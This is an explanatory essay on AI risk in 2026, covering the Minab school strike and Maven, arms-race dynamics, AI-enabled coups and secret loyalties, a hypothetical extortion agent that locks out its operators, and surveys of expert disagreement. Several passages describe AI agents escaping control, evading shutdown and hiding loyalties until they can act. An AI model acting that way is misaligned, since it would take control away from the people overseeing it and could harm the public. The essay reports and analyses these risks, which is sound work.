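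In a poorly integrated system, parts that work on their own fail when combined. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier movements and predicted her path afresh. Uber had also switched off the car's own emergency braking during computer control so that the two systems would not interfere with each other.

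Uber was relying on the person in the driver's seat to brake instead, but that person was watching a phone. People often place too much trust in automation that is nearly always right. Someone who has seen a system get 1,000 decisions right will find it hard to check the next one as carefully as the first.

Networks make all of this worse, because a company can install the same mistake on millions of devices at once, as CrowdStrike did.

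### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, puts it at 175 or more.

US forces were using the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted messages and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It can also suggest which unit should strike a target and with what weapon.

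The basic cause of the strike is fairly well established. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) reported much the same, but both newspapers relied on unnamed sources. President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

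AI's part in the strike is disputed. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Six months later, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian deaths, and reliance on Maven. The two accounts differ less than their headlines do, because relying too much on software is also a human mistake.

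Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, had predicted in an interview that Democracy Now! replayed that people would look back on the overall campaign as the first large combat operation driven by AI.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites a source close to the company who said Claude did not draw up target lists. Other reports say it suggested about 1,000 targets, and no public evidence settles which account is right. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a military spokesperson as saying the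 military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes.

The reported details fit Sarma's worry much better than the idea of a machine deciding to attack children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noted that the building was a school, but nobody saw the note because the military's systems were not connected. Maven reportedly took over the old military label and nobody checked it, according to heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. The targeting software contained warnings to re-check old intelligence, but three sources told CNN that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

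The speed of the strikes probably made targets harder to check. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, although the military had probably chosen many targets before the war. Striking faster also causes more mistakes per day, even if the error rate stays the same. If 1% of the targets on a list are wrong, a force that strikes ten targets a day makes one mistake every ten days, while a force that strikes 1,000 makes ten a day.

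Still, the US military made similar mistakes before it had such tools. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and in 2015 a strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up these errors if it simply copies existing military tasks. There is also no good evidence that AI has made strikes safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed AI's early use in Somalia and found none.

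The Minab deaths were therefore most likely the result of a human mistake that a fast, poorly connected process failed to catch. It is unknown whether the school would have survived if the same officers had worked without AI. Under the counting rule that separates independent actors from faults, the deaths count as the result of faults in a deliberate military attack, because nobody has suggested that an AI system was pursuing its own aim.

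### Do existing dangers come first?

Badly built systems and people who use AI clearly do more harm now than autonomous AI does. A single mistaken strike killed more than 150 people, and governments already use AI to watch millions. Nobody has traced a death to an AI agent that attacked a network without being told to.

But a danger's present size is a poor predictor of its future size when it may be growing fast. By the end of January 2020, Covid-19 had killed just over 200 people, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that seasonal flu kills every year, but it went on to kill millions. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the cyber risks of AI had arrived and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind".

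Early warnings can also be wrong. In 1976 a new swine flu killed one American soldier, and the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine gave several hundred of them a paralysing illness. People cannot tell from a few early cases whether a warning is right, so they have to look at how the danger works.

Misuse is growing too, because any improvement that makes an AI agent better at attacking networks on its own also makes it better at spying for a government. Comparing today's surveillance with future autonomous AI would therefore be unfair. The worst outcomes are also similar, because a dictatorship that no longer needed its people's cooperation might last as long as one run by AI.

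Faulty systems would usually be easier to recover from, since they do not resist repair. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. A faster automated system without Petrov might have helped start a nuclear war, even if it had neither intelligence nor malice.

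### A race can turn misuse into loss of control

Governments and companies that want to gain power through AI may build systems they cannot control, because each fears that a rival will gain that power first. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of China because each generation of AI can help build the next, so a small lead might keep growing. A Chinese official who accepted his reasoning would have the same motive to hurry.

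As an invented example, suppose two developers each have a 4% chance of losing control of their next system, and each could cut that chance to 1% by spending six more months on safety.

| Who waits | Chance that at least one loses control |
|---|---|
| Both | 2% |
| One | 5% |
| Neither | 8% |

A developer that waits alone reduces the total risk from 8% to 5%, but gives its rival a six-month lead. If it thinks the rival's victory would be a disaster, it may rush, although both would be safer if both waited. They could agree to wait, but each would need a way to check that the other was waiting.

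Removing people from the chain of command has a similar effect, because soldiers who might refuse a dictator's orders could also cut the power to a data centre. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time.

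Secret loyalties make the two dangers hard to tell apart even in testing. A system waiting to serve a plotter and one waiting to pursue its own aim would both behave well until they had a chance to act. Auditors who could expose one might therefore be able to expose the other.

### When the person who started it cannot stop it

Long before AI agents existed, people lost control of software they had released. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that was probably not meant to do damage. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another regardless, in case the owner had faked the answer. This happened so often that copies piled up until machines stopped working. The worm reached an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. A friend of Morris's tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but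 the network was so disrupted that they arrived too late to help much.

Some people with worse intentions will release AI agents. In 2023 an anonymous user told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It searched for information about nuclear weapons, posted on Twitter and achieved nothing. Later agents are far more capable. The Russian hackers in Anthropic's September report used agents to check whether security products could detect their malicious software, and to keep rebuilding it until the products could not. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

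Anthropic could ban those hackers because they used its models. A similar group using an open-weight model might struggle to stop its own agents if they spread to computers the group could not reach.

Suppose a gang tells such an agent to extort money from hospitals in one country, and lets it rent servers with the ransoms. After a patient dies, the gang tries to stop the agent, but it has already changed the passwords to its servers and started extorting hospitals abroad, because nobody had limited its targets or its spending. Deaths before the gang tried to stop the agent count as harm from criminals, and later ones as harm from loss of control, although the agent is still pursuing the aim the gang gave it. Careless design contributed to both. The hospitals would need the same backups in both cases, but once the gang had lost control, arresting its members would no longer end the attacks.

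## Why do people in the industry disagree about the danger?

People in the AI and security industries disagree mainly because they differ on how fast the world can change and which side should have to prove its case. They are also often talking about different disasters or different decades, so some of them disagree less than they seem to. Money probably affects which dangers and remedies they emphasise, but even people paid only to forecast have disagreed enormously.

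### The split in 2015 and in 2026

In October 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Three months later Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates agreed and wrote that he did not understand why some people were not concerned. Pioneers of connected devices were calmer. Underkoffler did not think machine learning systems could decide to act on the world, and Sarma was more afraid of stupid systems than of clever ones.

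The earlier argument was about machines that nobody had built. By autumn 2026, the most prominent warnings came from people building the most capable AI, while many of the sceptics worked in network security. Musk was still worried, but he now ran an AI company. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown with the words "Dario is right". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed too.

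### Who claims what

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, estimated that AI had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next ten years. He added that the company was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. According to *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, from the Chinese news site TMTPost, Hubinger considered today's models low-risk but worried about AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, because nobody has yet found a way to align such a system.

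News reports differ on whether the 10% figure came with a condition. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, describes it as the chance "without proper safeguards". If that description is right, the researcher's overall estimate could be lower. For example, if there were an even chance of getting safeguards that removed the danger completely, a 10% risk without them would mean a 5% risk overall.

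Some academics hold much more extreme views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thought it was effectively zero.

| Person | Position | Claim | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Safety researcher at Anthropic | AI could kill all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
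| Jacob Coxon | Former Anthropic researcher | AI causes human extinction | 10 years | 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Academic and AI pioneer | AI kills everyone | 10 years | Calls 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Academic | Existential catastrophe | No date | 99% |
| Yann LeCun | Academic, formerly at Meta | Existential catastrophe | No date | Effectively zero |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | Agents could become able to take over the internet | 6–12 months | None given |
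| Ciaran Martin | Former head of the NCSC | Amodei's forecast is "not a credible warning" | 6–12 months | None given |
| Rob T. Lee | Security trainer at SANS | The risk is above zero, but catastrophe is not inevitable | No date | None given |

Neither of the security professionals in the table gave a number, so nobody can tell how much they disagree with Hubinger. Lee might think the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in 20.

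In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of a vaguer disaster, things going "really, really badly" with AI, at 25%. In November 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks "very small". The two statements are compatible if he doubts that people will make those choices.

### Different disasters

Some of these people do not contradict one another. Matt Hartman, the former US cybersecurity official, says companies can control the agents they run today, while Hubinger fears systems that do not exist yet. In criticizing the botnet forecast, Martin does not address whether a superintelligence could kill people some other way, such as with an engineered disease.

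One person's estimates can also vary widely depending on how danger is defined. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Christiano's p(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, as about 50%. That is about five times Hubinger's figure, but the two estimates are for different questions. On the question closest to Hubinger's, Christiano's answer was 11%.

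*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses debates on the Lex Fridman podcast and separates differences over definitions from differences over facts, causes and morals. Clearer definitions can resolve the first kind quickly, but the others may last for years.

### What happened when forecasters argued it out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the risks from threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting short-term events. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

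The institute then brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views and gave them eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the 11 members of the concerned group were all experts. Their median answers were:

| Question | Concerned group | Sceptics |
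|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same question at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century but disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics expected humans to stay in charge for centuries after AI could out-think them at most work. They thought killing everyone would remain difficult, and some expected machines to struggle with physical tasks.

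The last row suggests that time horizons explain part of the disagreement. But it also covers milder outcomes, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, so the groups' estimates may be closer partly because the question was broader. Their estimates for the period before 2100 remained more than a hundredfold apart.

Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. In a project run by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The researchers found deeper differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

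These 22 people are not a representative sample of their professions. The organisers chose them because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped find the concerned group.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions in the original tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6%. This is a reason to distrust the sceptics' sense of how fast AI will improve. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can underestimate AI's progress and still be right that people will keep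 control of it.

### Professional experience

Field's survey compared people in different jobs. He invited 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
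| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of belief, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and another that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. The groups differed much more over whether people could switch AI off than over whether it would try to protect itself.

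He suggests that some sceptics do not know the arguments. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, a central part of the argument that AI might seek power, or had only heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to think people overstated the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Reading a short passage about AI risk did not clearly change people's minds. People may also study the subject because they already worry about it.

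Field's sample included only about ten safety researchers. Most came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey, so their answers may not be typical.

*Secure What Is Already Here* (Lee, 2026) compares AI safety to teaching a teenager the rules of the road, and cybersecurity to checking the seatbelts and brakes. Security professionals know from their work that several imperfect controls together can stop a skilled intruder. They have less reason to know whether those controls would stop a system more capable than any human, because nobody has faced one.

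### Access to unreleased models

Company staff can see models that outsiders cannot. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release, so outsiders could not assess it beforehand. Johnson reports Martin's complaint that AI company heads issue dire warnings with little transparency.

But people with similar access still disagree. Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that they were "gambling with our lives". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks careful companies can make the risks very small. LeCun spent years leading AI research at Meta without becoming alarmed. People also disagreed in 2015, before such models existed.

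Access to evidence inside companies could still matter more in future. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but said they would change their minds if they saw real demonstrations, such as an evaluator like METR finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such evidence would probably appear inside a company first. But learning the answer to one of the best test questions would, on average, have narrowed the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

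### Who has to prove their case?

People who expect a catastrophe must explain why the future will differ from the past. In a discussion of the study, one commenter noted that no technology had ever killed everyone and nobody had ever built a superintelligence, so sceptics could point to history. Another replied that this did not excuse the concerned group, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong.

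Sceptics argue that disaster would require many steps, and that multiplying their probabilities gives a small number. The concerned group replies that human survival also requires many things to go right. If it required five, each with an independent 90% chance, the chance of all five would be 59%, leaving a 41% chance of disaster.

People who start with different estimates of the risk also react differently to the same news. Suppose an incident is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% should raise it to about 1%, and someone who put it at 20% should raise it to about 71%. Both would be reasoning correctly, but the gap between their estimates would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 70. This may be why the Hugging Face attack seemed like confirmation to some people and a security failure to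 others.

Professional habits probably add to the difference. Martin asked how a swarm would break in and survive, which is what a security team would ask about any claimed attack. Hubinger's concern is closer to that of a drug regulator, who expects the maker to show that a product is safe before anyone takes it. The burden of proof is one of the best supported of the six explanations, because the studies found that the two groups still disagreed after they understood each other's arguments.

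### Who gains from each view?

AI companies can gain from warnings about their own products. Saying that a model might take over the internet makes it sound powerful and therefore worth buying, and strict rules may be easier for a large company to follow than for a small one. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's essay would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic" by making the case against open-source AI. Quartz had already described Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement".

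Companies can also lose from the rules they ask for. Testing and waiting periods delay sales, and legal liability could be expensive. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that following AI safety laws should not protect companies from being sued. That would be an odd request from someone who wanted only to hurt competitors. Musk's support is also hard to interpret because he competes with Anthropic but sells it data centre capacity.

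Security companies sell protection, so their employees have an interest in what customers fear. Guerrero-Saade works for one, SentinelOne, and advises OpenAI. Hartman works for Merlin Group, and Lee's employer sells security training. Lee complained that none of the three experts who briefed US senators on AI in September had made a career in cybersecurity. He may well be right, but his proposed solution would create more work for his profession.

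The security and AI industries both benefit most from a danger that is serious but manageable. Few people would buy security software against an unstoppable superintelligence, and few governments would let a company build one if they thought disaster was certain. Mowshowitz says Amodei "has to take this position", because Anthropic's strategy is justified only by the belief that care can make AI safe enough.

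Safety researchers and academics have interests too. Fear of AI can bring them grants, readers and a sense of importance, and scepticism can also sell books. Coxon gave up a job to issue his warning, which suggests he was sincere but doesn't show he was right.

Lee proposes another test of sincerity: whether people who predict doom are emptying their retirement accounts. This is a poor test because someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction within a decade still expects a 90% chance of needing the money.

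If someone stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. People's interests are also a poor guide to their views. Hubinger, Coxon and Amodei all worked for the same company but reached different conclusions about what it should do, and Musk was worried before he had an AI company to promote.

### Slowing down

People who think the main problem is building systems nobody can control want more time. In September Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

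In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to better protect the model's files and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

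The delay may matter more to Anthropic's competitors than to the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this estimate is probably slightly too low. The effect is small partly because other research continues, so the company can find better methods while it waits. But the estimate measures only lost time, and better protection against theft would be useful even if it delayed nothing.

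Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would initially require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project expects these waiting periods to have larger effects if developers keep using them as AI advances:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all office work |
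|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the forecast for the longer period generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model.

People who worry about AI disagree about how much time is needed to make it safe. Amodei considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, because they think making superintelligence safe will take many years. They disagree with Amodei more about how hard AI is to align than about whether it is dangerous.

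### Tighter controls, and what both camps accept

Those who see the 2026 incidents as security failures want companies to control their agents better. Hartman admits that the monitoring and permission limits he recommends would reduce capability and speed. His approach would therefore slow some uses of AI too, though it would not stop companies from training more powerful models.

Lee wants investigators to treat an agent's escape like any other break-in by establishing a timeline, preserving evidence and calculating the cost. He reports that METR and its partner Redwood Research spent roughly $400,000 on AI use to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack, while estimates of OpenAI's clean-up costs range from $4 million to $15 million.

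The two camps agree on more safeguards than their arguments suggest. Security professionals told Johnson that the industry lacked truly independent review, which Amodei's embedded evaluators could help provide. Altman also said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators. Lifland and colleagues support such evaluators too, along with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and public reports of serious incidents. Better monitoring and protection of model files would be useful whichever camp is right, because they help against thieves, careless companies and misaligned agents.

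People in the industry are less likely to agree on what should happen when evaluators cannot tell whether a model is safe. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland and colleagues support that power but warn that the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputed decisions. Someone who thinks the developer must prove safety would block a model whose safety is uncertain, while someone who wants evidence of a specific danger would probably allow it under close monitoring.
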